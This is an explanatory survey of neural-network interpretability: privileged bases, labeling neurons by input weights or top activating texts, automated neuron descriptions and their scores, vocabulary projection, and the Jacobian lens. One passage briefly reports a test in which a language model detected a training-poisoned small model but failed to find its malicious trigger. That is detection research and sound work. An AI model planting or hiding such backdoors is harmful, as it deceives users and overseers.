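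ReLU can privilege the neuron axes without making each neuron respond to a single feature. For example, to copy a two-dimensional stream of apple and banana, the recipe in *The Transformer Cookbook* uses four ReLU neurons whose inputs are apple, −apple, banana and −banana. Four neurons whose inputs are apple + banana, apple − banana and the negatives of these can produce the same output for every input, given suitable output weights. ReLU privileges the neuron axes in both layers, but each neuron responds to a single fruit only in the first.

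Elhage and colleagues call a representation basis-aligned if every feature's direction is a single axis. Alignment alone doesn't guarantee that each neuron has only one meaning, because two features, such as "cat" and "car", can share an axis.

### Axes that training singles out

Features can also align with a basis where the architecture gives little reason for it. In large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. If features pointed in random directions, a large feature would spread over all d coordinates, with only about 1/√d of its size on each. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of its 1,280 stream coordinates had outliers.

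Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. In a random basis, the entries of an activation vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far higher, but rotating them brought it almost exactly to 3. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that doesn't depend on the choice of basis didn't remove the excess kurtosis. With that version in place, rotating the trained model's weights hardly changed its loss of about 3.02, so the finished model didn't depend on its axes.

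Next they trained models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers' weights. These models learned just as well. When all layers shared one rotation, the heavy tails disappeared from the stream and appeared in the coordinates of the weights. They took this as evidence, though not conclusive, that the cause was Adam, the training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately and so depends on the axes. A follow-up on LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the outliers in a model with 12 million parameters and found no privileged basis in the stream after replacing Adam with plain gradient descent. Adam is therefore the likely cause, at least in small models. These results don't show that the outlier coordinates mean anything, since a by-product of the training algorithm may not represent anything in the text.

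### Do features align with neurons?

The clearest evidence that the nonlinear function causes alignment comes from small image networks. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) with nonlinear functions that act along axes other than the usual coordinate axes. After training, the activations clustered around the new axes and showed no preference for the usual ones. Godfrey and colleagues similarly found that, in larger image classifiers, rotating the basis reduced the share of units that matched a human concept where a ReLU followed, but not in two networks without a ReLU at that point.

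Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, rotated a trained image network's activations just before the ReLU, froze the layers up to that point and retrained the rest. Accuracy fell about as much as it would have with random weights in the frozen layers. But networks that started from different random weights didn't arrive at the same neurons, even after the best possible reordering. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) did find that the axes of separately trained image networks match better than chance, but that is still far from a shared list of neurons that would let someone carry labels from one network to another.

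For language models, Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, an MIT master's thesis, compared six sets of directions in GPT-2. Kearney took 12 linguistic concepts, sampled 5,000 tokens with each concept and 5,000 without, and measured how far the stream pointed along each direction. A threshold on that one number then had to tell the two groups apart, where guessing would score 0.50. Each set's score is that of its best direction. These are some of the scores for the stream just before the feed-forward layer, with layers numbered from 0:

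| Concept | Layer | Input weights | Output weights | Singular vectors of W_in | Stream axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past-tense verb | 2 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| In a noun phrase | 2 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Plural noun | 6 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Third-to-last token in sentence | 5 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

(The singular vectors are perpendicular directions that summarize what W_in responds to.)

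The neurons' input weights did best on most concepts, which Kearney took as support for the privileged-basis argument. The output weights came second, which that argument doesn't predict, because no nonlinear function directly follows them. Kearney's partial explanation is that many neurons write in nearly the same direction as they read. The number of directions may also matter. There are four times as many neurons as stream dimensions, so the input and output weights each had four times as many chances to include a good direction. This could explain the three-point gap in the last row, but hardly the 20-point gap on past-tense verbs.

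A bigger limitation is that all six sets consist of directions in the residual stream. The thesis shows that neurons read from informative directions, but it doesn't compare the neuron basis with rotations of the hidden layer. One could make this comparison by mixing the rows of W_in with a random rotation, which gives the same number of directions, and checking whether the new directions score worse than the original rows.

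Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to strengthen the alignment between features and neurons in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022). They replaced the usual nonlinear function with SoLU, which multiplies each number by its softmax weight. SoLU leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), so a feature loses strength if it spreads over several neurons. Evaluators who didn't know which model a neuron came from spent a minute or two reading the text that activated it most. They found a plausible single explanation for about 60% of neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35% in ordinary ones. In the largest model, which had 64 layers, the rates were closer, at 42% with SoLU and 33% without.

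SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after it restored the performance but also scaled small, spread-out activations back up. For a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", weak activations after the LayerNorm were much more often on unrelated text. The researchers suspected that features not aligned with neurons were passing through in this way. They later became more pessimistic about their measure as well, because a neuron can have one meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is weakly active.

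Anthropic's researchers then turned to directions learned by sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rebuild activations from a few active units. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as those learned directions, and used the neurons to trace how models compute particular answers. A few neurons can be enough for such a trace even if each one has other roles on other inputs.

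## Naming a neuron by what activates it

People get input-side labels, such as "TV shows", by reading a neuron's input weights or by running text through the model and looking at the passages that activate the neuron most. The two methods can give different labels for the same neuron.

### Reading the input weights

One can interpret a neuron's weights by taking the dot product of kᵢ with vectors that already have labels. The token embeddings are the easiest choice, since each belongs to a known token. If kᵢ has its largest dot products with the embeddings of "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Friday", the neuron appears to detect weekdays. Known directions in the stream for features such as "plural" can be used too, and their dot products with kᵢ are then entries of the matrix M.

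This method doesn't depend on a choice of text, but it does need names for directions in the stream at the neuron's own layer. Token embeddings are therefore most useful in early layers. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave the raw weights of small networks to two large language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The language models identified which game a network played almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. They relied mostly on the layout of the input layer, where the weights connect to inputs with known meanings. In all 10 runs of another test, Astra picked out a small language model that had been poisoned during training, but it never found the trigger for the model's malicious behavior.

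*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) tries to extract more information from the weights of two ordinary language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It uses a vector's *vocabulary projection*, which is the list of token scores produced by multiplying the vector by the unembedding matrix. (Gemma's unembedding matrix reuses the token embeddings, so for Gemma this is the same comparison as above.) The paper's method, ROTATE, searches for vectors close to a neuron's input weights whose projections have high kurtosis, so that a few tokens stand out and the rest score near the average. It then hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times in all. Each vector is meant to isolate one of the concepts mixed together in the neuron.

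Although the search uses no text, a language model wrote the descriptions from each vector's top tokens and from texts that matched it. To test each description, a language model wrote 40 texts that fit it and 40 that didn't. The description passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more strongly on average. In Llama, 71% passed in layer 18 and 58% in layer 22. In Gemma, 46–47% passed. The random baseline was 17–25%. A simpler method, also tested in Gemma, took the top tokens of the neuron's whole projection, hid them and took the next ones. It did no better than chance, which suggests that the first few tokens on a neuron's list are not a reliable label.

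Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single vectors from a neuron's input weights k. The activation fell to nearly zero on texts that matched the removed vector and hardly changed on others. This difference is partly due to how they matched texts to vectors. They assigned each text to the vector v that had the largest dot product with the stream x, and removing v changes k · x by (k · v)(v · x), which tends to be largest for those texts. The near-complete loss of activation still shows that the neuron's other vectors contributed little on those texts.

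### Reading the texts that activate a neuron

Geva and colleagues used the other method in their study of keys. Their annotators read the 25 passages that activated each neuron most and counted a pattern if it appeared in at least three of them. They found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, so this early study gave little support for giving each neuron a single label.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* has a cleaner example, neuron 2461 in layer 1 of a small model run on simple stories. The input to the neuron's nonlinear function, GELU, averages −2.0, with a standard deviation of 1.1. It reaches 3.5 to 3.9 on speech verbs such as "announced" and "whispered", and falls to between −6.4 and −7.2 mostly on "is" and "are". The paper describes the neuron as a speech-verb detector, based on the top examples.

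GELU turns −2.0 into about −0.05 and −7 into practically zero, so after GELU, "is" looks much like any other word that isn't a speech verb. Someone who collected only the highest activations would never learn how strongly "is" and "are" lower the neuron's pre-activation. This could matter if the residual stream represented both a speech verb and "is" at the same position, because the neuron might then stay inactive despite the verb.

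### When weights and examples disagree

Suppose a ReLU neuron has a weight of 1.0 on feature A, a weight of 0.4 on feature B, and a bias of −0.5. Feature A is rare and has strength 1 when it occurs. Feature B is common and has strength 5. If A occurs on one token in 10,000 and B on one in 100, independently of each other, a million tokens would contain roughly the following:

| Features on the token | Activation | Number of tokens |
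|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 99 |
| B alone | 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 9,999 |
| A and B | 1.0 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 1 |

Based on the weights, the label should be "A". But the top 20 examples all contain B, and only one also contains A, so anyone reading them would write "B". The tokens with A alone rank below all 10,000 tokens with B.

Both labels are partly right. One unit of A raises the input to ReLU more than one unit of B does, but B has a strength of 5 when it is present. The size of a unit is also a convention. If B's direction vector were five times as long, B's strength would be 1 and its weight 2.0, so B would have the larger weight. Ranking features by weight therefore also requires knowing how strong each feature usually is, which has to be measured on text. But labels based on examples depend on which texts are used, and in a collection without B, the same neuron would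 look like a detector of A.

Tokens with B account for more than 99% of this neuron's total activation, so "B" is the better label for predicting the neuron's activation on ordinary text. A label meant to cover everything that can activate the neuron would also need to include "A".

### Starting from a known feature

*Sparse probing* starts with a feature and looks for the neurons that carry it. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) did this for more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained classifiers to detect a feature, such as whether a text is in French, from the activations of at most k neurons. With k = 1, the classifier is a threshold on a single neuron's activation. Early layers tended to represent features with small combinations of neurons, while middle layers had some neurons that seemed dedicated to one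 feature of the context.

A neuron can be a good probe for a feature without the feature being a good label for the neuron. Suppose a threshold on one neuron correctly classifies 95% of French tokens and 95% of other tokens, and 1% of the text is French. Out of 10,000 tokens, 95 of the 100 French tokens pass the threshold, along with 495 of the 9,900 others. Only 16% of the tokens that pass are French, so although the neuron is useful for finding French, the label "French" would be wrong for most of the tokens on which it is active.

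### Automating the description

Human annotators can't read examples for every neuron in a large model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the work to GPT-4 and applied it to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, describe the procedure:

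1. Run 50,000 text excerpts through the model and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show a language model these excerpts, with the neuron's activation on every token, and ask for a short description.
3. Give only the description to a second language model, the *simulator*, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token of some test excerpts.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

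The correlation is the description's score. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and 0 means no linear relationship. Here is an example with made-up activations on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Submissions | are | due | September | 1st | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 8 | |
| Predicted from "deadlines" | 2 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 0.95 |
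| Predicted from "academic conferences" | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −0.39 |

The score doesn't depend on the overall size of the activations, so dividing all the real activations by ten wouldn't change it. It does depend on the test excerpts. Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of text may contain hardly any activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top examples and random text, and these scores were higher.

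They also had a stricter score, which they used less because it takes a lot of compute. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions, measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, and compared this with the change from replacing every activation with the neuron's average. The score is 1 if the predictions leave the model's output unchanged, and 0 if they are no better than the average. Atkinson and Feucht report that the researchers found correlation a reasonable proxy for this score.

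Most of the results were poor. OpenAI's announcement of the same name reports that just over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and that most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting. The average score was 0.151, and a straight-line fit with a correlation of that size accounts for about 2% of the variation. Scores were lower in later layers and dropped sharply in larger models. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the most confident descriptions had high error rates.

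The low scores are partly due to GPT-4, which wrote worse descriptions than people did. Scores improved when the researchers had it think of counterexamples and revise its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them. But some neurons may have no good short description. Bills and colleagues also searched layer 10 for directions that were easy to describe, repeatedly adjusting a direction to raise its score. These directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favors the directions because the researchers had optimized them for the score, but it shows that the method can produce good descriptions when there is something simple to describe.

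A simpler way to predict a neuron's activation is to look up each token in a table of the neuron's average activation on that token. If a description predicts activations no better than this table, it may have captured little more than a list of words. Bills and colleagues used such comparisons to find neurons whose activations depend on context, including some that respond to similes.

### Better descriptions and more generous scores

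In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about five cents each. They gave each neuron two descriptions, one for its most positive activations and one for its most negative, because these neurons are gated and can have negative activations. They marked the strongly activating tokens in each excerpt instead of listing a number for every token, and they trained a small model as the simulator. Their most effective change was to generate many descriptions for each neuron, 25 in the final version, and keep the one that scored best.

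Candidate descriptions of the same neuron could score very differently. For one neuron in the last layer, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. Several of this neuron's top examples were in languages other than English, and someone skimming them for a shared topic could easily have missed the shared letters.

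On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert spent about 3.6 minutes per neuron, and at that pace the whole model would take more than 27,000 hours. But the expert tried only three descriptions per neuron on average, while the automated method tried 25. It might be fairer to conclude that the automated method is about as good as a person working quickly, which is still remarkable at five cents a neuron.

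The increase from 0.151 to 0.61 is harder to interpret, because the two projects used different models, texts and simulators. When Choi and colleagues scored the same 100 neurons with a simulator they had not trained for the task, the score for the automated descriptions fell from 0.61 to 0.38, and the score for the human ones fell from 0.55 to 0.34. The descriptions themselves had not changed, so a score depends on the simulator as well as the label. A simulator can also learn to use wording that a human reader would find uninformative.

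The choice of test excerpts also matters. For each neuron, Choi and colleagues used five random excerpts and the 20 from a very large collection that activated it most strongly. This leaves out nearly everything between very strong activity and typical text. They found that neurons important to a particular answer often had activations below the range covered by the neurons' descriptions. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

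Avrahamy and colleagues compared these descriptions with ones that combine the vectors ROTATE finds in a neuron's input weights. A language model saw a text that activated the neuron and chose the description that better explained the activation. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, it chose the ROTATE description in 63–69% of comparisons. Another method gave a language model both top examples and top tokens from the neuron's weights. ROTATE's advantage over this method nearly disappeared on the strongest activations. The example with features A and B would suggest this result, since top examples are good evidence about a neuron's strongest activations and weaker evidence about the rest.

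### Several descriptions for one neuron

A single description can get a good score while missing half of what a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on legal terms (1% of tokens) and cooking terms (another 1%), and 0 on everything else. If the label is "legal terms" and the simulator applies it perfectly, the correlation is 0.70, which is higher than the average of 0.61 for Llama's neurons.

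Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, give each neuron five descriptions. PRISM takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of the neuron's activations, groups them by meaning into five clusters, and has a language model describe each cluster. OpenAI listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's descriptions of it included both quantities and indefinite articles.

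PRISM scores a description without using a simulator. A language model writes ten texts that fit the description, and the score is the probability that one of them, picked at random, activates the neuron more strongly than a random text does. A useless description should score about 0.5.

| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's single description, by the method of Bills and colleagues | 0.64 | – |
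| Single description that also uses the neuron's output side | – | 0.55 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Only the best of the five descriptions improves on a single description. On average, the five are no better than a single description, and for Llama they are barely better than chance. Choosing the best of five also raises the score by luck. With ten texts per description and 1,000 random texts for comparison, the score of a useless description would vary by about 0.09 from one set of texts to another, and the best of five useless ones would average about 0.61. PRISM's best descriptions score well above that, so some of them capture something real. But a user who sees all five needs to know which to believe, and the best-of-five score doesn't show that.

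Another limitation of PRISM is that it uses a fixed number of clusters, so it produces five descriptions even for a neuron with one meaning. Kopf and colleagues handle this by measuring how similar the five descriptions are. In a study with eight features and seven participants, this measure agreed fairly well with the participants' judgments of whether the descriptions belonged together.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of descriptions vary between neurons. GPT-4o first writes a broad description from the top examples, then splits it into separate conditions. NeuronScope groups similar conditions and rewrites one description per group up to five times, with eight candidates each time, using a simulator's score as feedback. This gave about five descriptions per neuron for Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These figures may not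 be typical, because the study used the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer.

The rewriting raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, for instance from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama. The paper compares these scores only with those of NeuronScope without the rewriting, so we can't tell from them whether several descriptions work better than one. It does compare some of its descriptions with ones that follow the method of Choi and colleagues. For one neuron, that method gives a single description, about certain US cities, such as Corvallis, Rolla and Pullman, often near the name of a university. NeuronScope gives three: the token "Rolla", towns known for a notable institution, and towns anywhere in the world. The third covers the other two almost completely. So several descriptions of a neuron don't have to mean several unrelated concepts, and the true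 concept here might be "college towns".

### What an input-side label leaves out

Even a perfect input-side label doesn't describe what the model does with the activation. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on periods. The label "periods" would be equally accurate whether the neuron makes the next word more likely to start with a capital letter or helps the model keep count of sentences.

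This gap is inherent in the method because a neuron's activation depends on its input weights, its bias and the stream, which the layer reads before adding the neuron's output to it. If someone reversed the sign of the neuron's output weights, or set them all to zero, the neuron would have the same activations on every text, and therefore the same top examples, description and correlation score. In the fruit layers, the neuron for "apple and banana" lowers yum in one version and raises it in another, and the two versions can't be distinguished by any collection of examples.

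The score computed by inserting predicted activations into the model depends on the output weights, but it only measures how much the prediction errors matter. It can show that "periods" is an accurate enough label to preserve the model's output without showing whether the neuron affects capital letters or a sentence count. *ADAG* (2026), a method for describing the parts of a model that contribute to a particular output, addresses this with two separate prompts to a language model, one about what text activates a neuron and the other about what kinds of continuation the neuron contributes to.

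## Naming a neuron by what it writes

The evidence for an output-side label starts with the output weights v, which the input-side methods mostly ignore. Because an active neuron can only add a multiple of v to the residual stream, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". (A steering vector is one that researchers add to the stream to change a model's behavior.)

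But v is only a list of d numbers, and someone still has to translate it into words.

### The vocabulary projection

The simplest translation is the vocabulary projection. Multiplying v by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token, gives every token t a score:

s_t = u_t · v, where u_t is the token's row of W_U

Take neuron 2 from the hand-worked layer, with output weights (1, −2), and suppose the vocabulary has five tokens.

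| Token | Row of W_U | Score |
|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, −1) | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| coffee | (0, −1) | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| the | (1, ½) | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Monday | (0, 1) | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Tuesday | (−1, 1) | −1 − 2 = −3 |

The top of the list suggests the label "drinks" and the bottom suggests "not weekdays". Someone who read only the top would miss half of what the neuron does. With a real vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, people usually read only the first and last few dozen tokens in the list.

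The model turns scores into probabilities with a softmax, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score. If the neuron has activation a, it adds a·s_t to the score of token t, which multiplies that token's weight in the softmax by exp(a·s_t). With an activation of 1, the odds of "tea" against "the" go up by a factor of e³, or about 20. With an activation of ½, they go up by a factor of about 4.5. (This ignores the final normalization, which matters later.)

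A positive score doesn't guarantee that a token becomes more likely. Suppose the model is already certain that the next word is "tea" or "coffee" and gives each 50%. An activation of 1 multiplies the weight of "tea" by 20.1 and that of "coffee" by 7.4, so the probability of "coffee" falls to 27%, although it is second on the neuron's list. In general, a small increase in the activation raises a token's probability only if its score is above the average score, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives:

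rate of change of log p_t = s_t − (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …)

So "promotes coffee" is shorthand for "promotes coffee over most other words", and whether that helps coffee depends on the competition.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) introduced the view that neurons promote sets of related tokens, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They treated the residual stream as a changing distribution over the vocabulary and each neuron's contribution as a small update to it. When they projected neurons' output weights onto the vocabulary in GPT-2 and another language model, the top tokens often had something in common that a person could name. One vector in GPT-2 had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top, and another had "which", "whose" and "whom". They also cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half by turning up ten neurons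 chosen for their top tokens. This is better evidence than a plausible list of words, since a list can look meaningful even if the neuron has no effect on the text.

### Why the projection works less well in early layers

The residual stream is a sum, so a vector that a neuron adds in layer 2 is still one of the terms at the end. The vocabulary projection describes this term's direct effect on the token scores. It leaves out the indirect effects, which arise when the vector changes what later layers add to the stream. A neuron in the last feed-forward layer has only a direct effect, apart from normalization, because no layers follow it. A neuron near the start of a 32-layer model is followed by about 30 attention layers and 30 feed-forward layers, so its direct effect may be the least important part of its influence.

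Here is a small example. Neuron 2 adds (1, −2), and a later layer has a ReLU neuron with input weights (0, −1) and output weights (−1, 2). If this later neuron is active, the added vector raises its activation by 0·1 + (−1)·(−2) = 2, so it writes an extra 2·(−1, 2) = (−2, 4). The total change to the final stream is

(1, −2) + (−2, 4) = (−1, 2)

which is the exact opposite of what neuron 2 wrote. In this context, neuron 2 promotes weekdays and suppresses drinks.

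Real cases are unlikely to be so neat. An early neuron might add a direction that later layers use to recognize a person's surname, and that direction need not resemble the embedding of any word the model will output. W_U will still give every token a score, so there will always be ten top-scoring tokens, even if they don't reflect how later layers use the direction. Lower layers may mostly produce output used by later layers, which may also be why Geva and colleagues found matching keys and values mainly in the upper layers.

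### The Jacobian lens

In interpretability research, a lens is a tool that turns activations into something readable, usually scores for tokens. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) surveys a family of them. The oldest, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. A neuron's vocabulary projection applies the unembedding to the neuron's output weights, so it also assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end.

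Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced this assumption with a measurement. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates how a small change to the stream at a given layer alters the final stream, and applies the unembedding to the result. A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change. Its entry in row i and column j is how fast output coordinate i changes as input coordinate j increases. For layer ℓ, the J-lens uses the average

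J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the final stream at the same position or a later one. The average runs over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts that resemble the text used in training. The result is one d × d matrix per layer. To read a neuron's output weights, one computes W_U J_ℓ v instead of W_U v and again looks at the highest and lowest tokens.

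In the example above, the Jacobian depends on whether the later neuron is active. If it is inactive, a change passes through as it is, and the Jacobian is the identity. If it is active, the Jacobian has rows (1, 1) and (0, −1), which turn (1, −2) into (−1, 2). Suppose the later neuron is active in three quarters of contexts. Then

J = ¼ × identity + ¾ × the other matrix, with rows (1, ¾) and (0, −½)

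J v = (−½, 1)

The scores are now 1½ for "Tuesday", 1 for "Monday", 0 for "the", −1 for "coffee" and −1½ for "tea". The J-lens labels the neuron "weekdays", which is right three times out of four, while the vocabulary projection labels it "drinks", which is right one time out of four.

Attention can carry what a neuron writes to other positions, where it can affect later words. The J-lens also covers these effects, which the vocabulary projection can't. The lens can therefore reveal words that the model isn't about to say. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the readings included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Most of a change's effect seems to occur at or near its own position, though. In *J-space, open models*, a set of experiments that the AI model Fable ran almost on its own, Elie reports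 that at most a quarter of the immediate effect reaches the next token, and only 3–6% in the deepest layers.

### What an average leaves out

The lens is useful because it averages over prompts, but the averaging is also the main reason to be careful with it. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes what a direction generally does with how the model uses it in that prompt. As *an exploration of the j lens* explains, averaging favors directions with a consistent effect and suppresses those whose effect varies with the context. If the later neuron in the example were active exactly half the time, J v would be (0, 0), and the lens would show no effect even though neuron 2 has a strong effect in every context.

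Neurons pose a further problem because J_ℓ averages over ordinary text, while a neuron is often active on only a small and unusual part of it. Suppose the later neuron is active in a quarter of all contexts, including every context in which neuron 2 is active. Then J v = (½, −1) and the label is "drinks", even though neuron 2 always promotes weekdays. Averaging only over contexts in which the neuron is active would be safer, but it would require a separate matrix for each neuron. Elie also cautions that the measurement changes with the text.

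The Jacobian also describes only small changes. If a neuron writes a lot, it can switch a later ReLU on or off, and extrapolating from the effect of a tiny change then gives the wrong answer.

Gurnee and colleagues report other limits. Readings from roughly the first third of the model are noisy and mostly uninterpretable, so the lens helps least in these early layers, where the vocabulary projection most needs correcting. The basic lens also has vectors only for concepts that fit in a single token. A neuron that writes "the next clause is a condition" would show up, if at all, as a few words that tend to occur in such clauses.

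Two later versions try to improve the estimate. The R-lens uses the same average but computes the Jacobians with layerwise relevance propagation, which uses modified rules to trace an output back to its inputs. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matching J-lenses and R-lenses for eight models, making it easy to check whether a label holds under both. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens as an early result. It addresses token positions whose very noisy gradients distort the average. It groups the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which in practice mostly discard the bad clusters. It also includes the R-lens correction and filters out spurious tokens. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens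 or the R-lens.

The J++ lens still produces a single matrix per layer, so it can mislabel a neuron that is active in unusual contexts.

### Shone and Dunlap's three findings

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic fellows program, November 23, 2026), Shone and Dunlap reconsider whether neurons are as hard to interpret as many researchers had concluded. They address three common objections: that a neuron is active on unrelated inputs, that the way a model represents a concept changes between layers, and that facts are spread over many neurons. They argue that all three look different if one examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' output vectors with the J-lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

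Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with all the evidence that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because a neuron that is active on both legal and cooking terms adds the same vector for both, and that vector may have just one readable meaning. The vector could also be a mixture, say of a "cat" direction and a "car" direction. Every activation would then add both, and one of them would usually be out of place. They found this second kind of mixing to be rare.

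The true rate could be higher if the J-lens reading determines what counts as a contribution, because a second concept that has no token of its own could then go unnoticed. The rate is also per case. If 1% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made a mixed contribution at a token, that would still be about 4,600 neurons, although most of these contributions would presumably be very small. Even at several times this rate, mixing would be much less common on the output side than on the input side, where annotators typically found several patterns per neuron.

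*Changes between layers.* The second finding is that a neuron's output vector v keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. A good test is to add v at a different layer. If adding it at layer 20 affects the model much as adding it at layer 10 does, the layers in between weren't essential to its meaning. Researchers could then compare neurons from different layers by their output vectors, and could give two neurons the same label if they write in nearly the same direction.

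The J-lens, which is meant to correct for changes between layers, may still be needed despite this, because the layers could share a code that differs from the unembedding's. Gurnee and colleagues found that coherent concepts appear only after an initial group of layers and that in the last few layers the readings switch to the predicted next token. If most layers share one code and the last few translate it into token scores, the vocabulary projection would misread nearly every neuron that writes in the shared code. The phrase "most layers" also allows for exceptions at both ends of the model.

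Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which supports the old observation that facts are spread out. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that a fact can be distributed and still be readable.

Both can be true because the neurons' contributions add up. Suppose the right answer scores 3.5 higher than the best wrong answer, and five neurons each contribute 1 to this lead. Ablating any one of them reduces the lead to 2.5, and the answer changes only after four are ablated. Someone who checked only whether the answer changed would conclude that no single neuron mattered, even though all five contribute equally to the lead. So a correct output-side label doesn't mean that the neuron is necessary, and we can't expect to remove a fact from a model by deleting one well-labeled neuron.

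### The "John" neuron

The best example in Shone and Dunlap is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It adds "John" both when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's activations are negative in these cases, so it adds the reverse of its output weights. Choi and colleagues' automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

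This neuron is a clear example of polysemanticity if we judge it by its inputs, because it responds to two largely unrelated topics, computer security and the New Testament. But its output is very simple, since it just adds "John", and it is unclear whether that should count as one meaning or two.

The best argument for a single meaning is that the neuron has only one vector to add. It can't add an evangelist vector in one context and a software vector in the other. Only a few layers follow layer 28, so they have little opportunity to treat the two Johns very differently, and the model has to produce the same word in both cases. The fruit layers have a similar neuron, which is active for an apple or a banana and adds "yum". Few people would say it has two meanings just because either fruit activates it.

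On the other hand, apples and bananas have something in common that makes "yum" the right response to both, while the two Johns share little besides a name. The label "adds John" also doesn't show that the neuron is connected to passwords. Someone who ablated it to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking tools could damage its knowledge of the Bible, and couldn't foresee this from the output-side label alone. If a neuron much earlier in the model added "John", later layers could combine it with the context to retrieve quite different facts, so its output would have two roles as well.

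Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, note that whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on what one counts as a single concept. For this neuron the choice seems to matter little, as long as the label includes both what the neuron writes and the contexts in which it writes it. "Adds 'John' in contexts that include password crackers and the Gospels" is accurate either way, though probably incomplete, because there are many other famous Johns.

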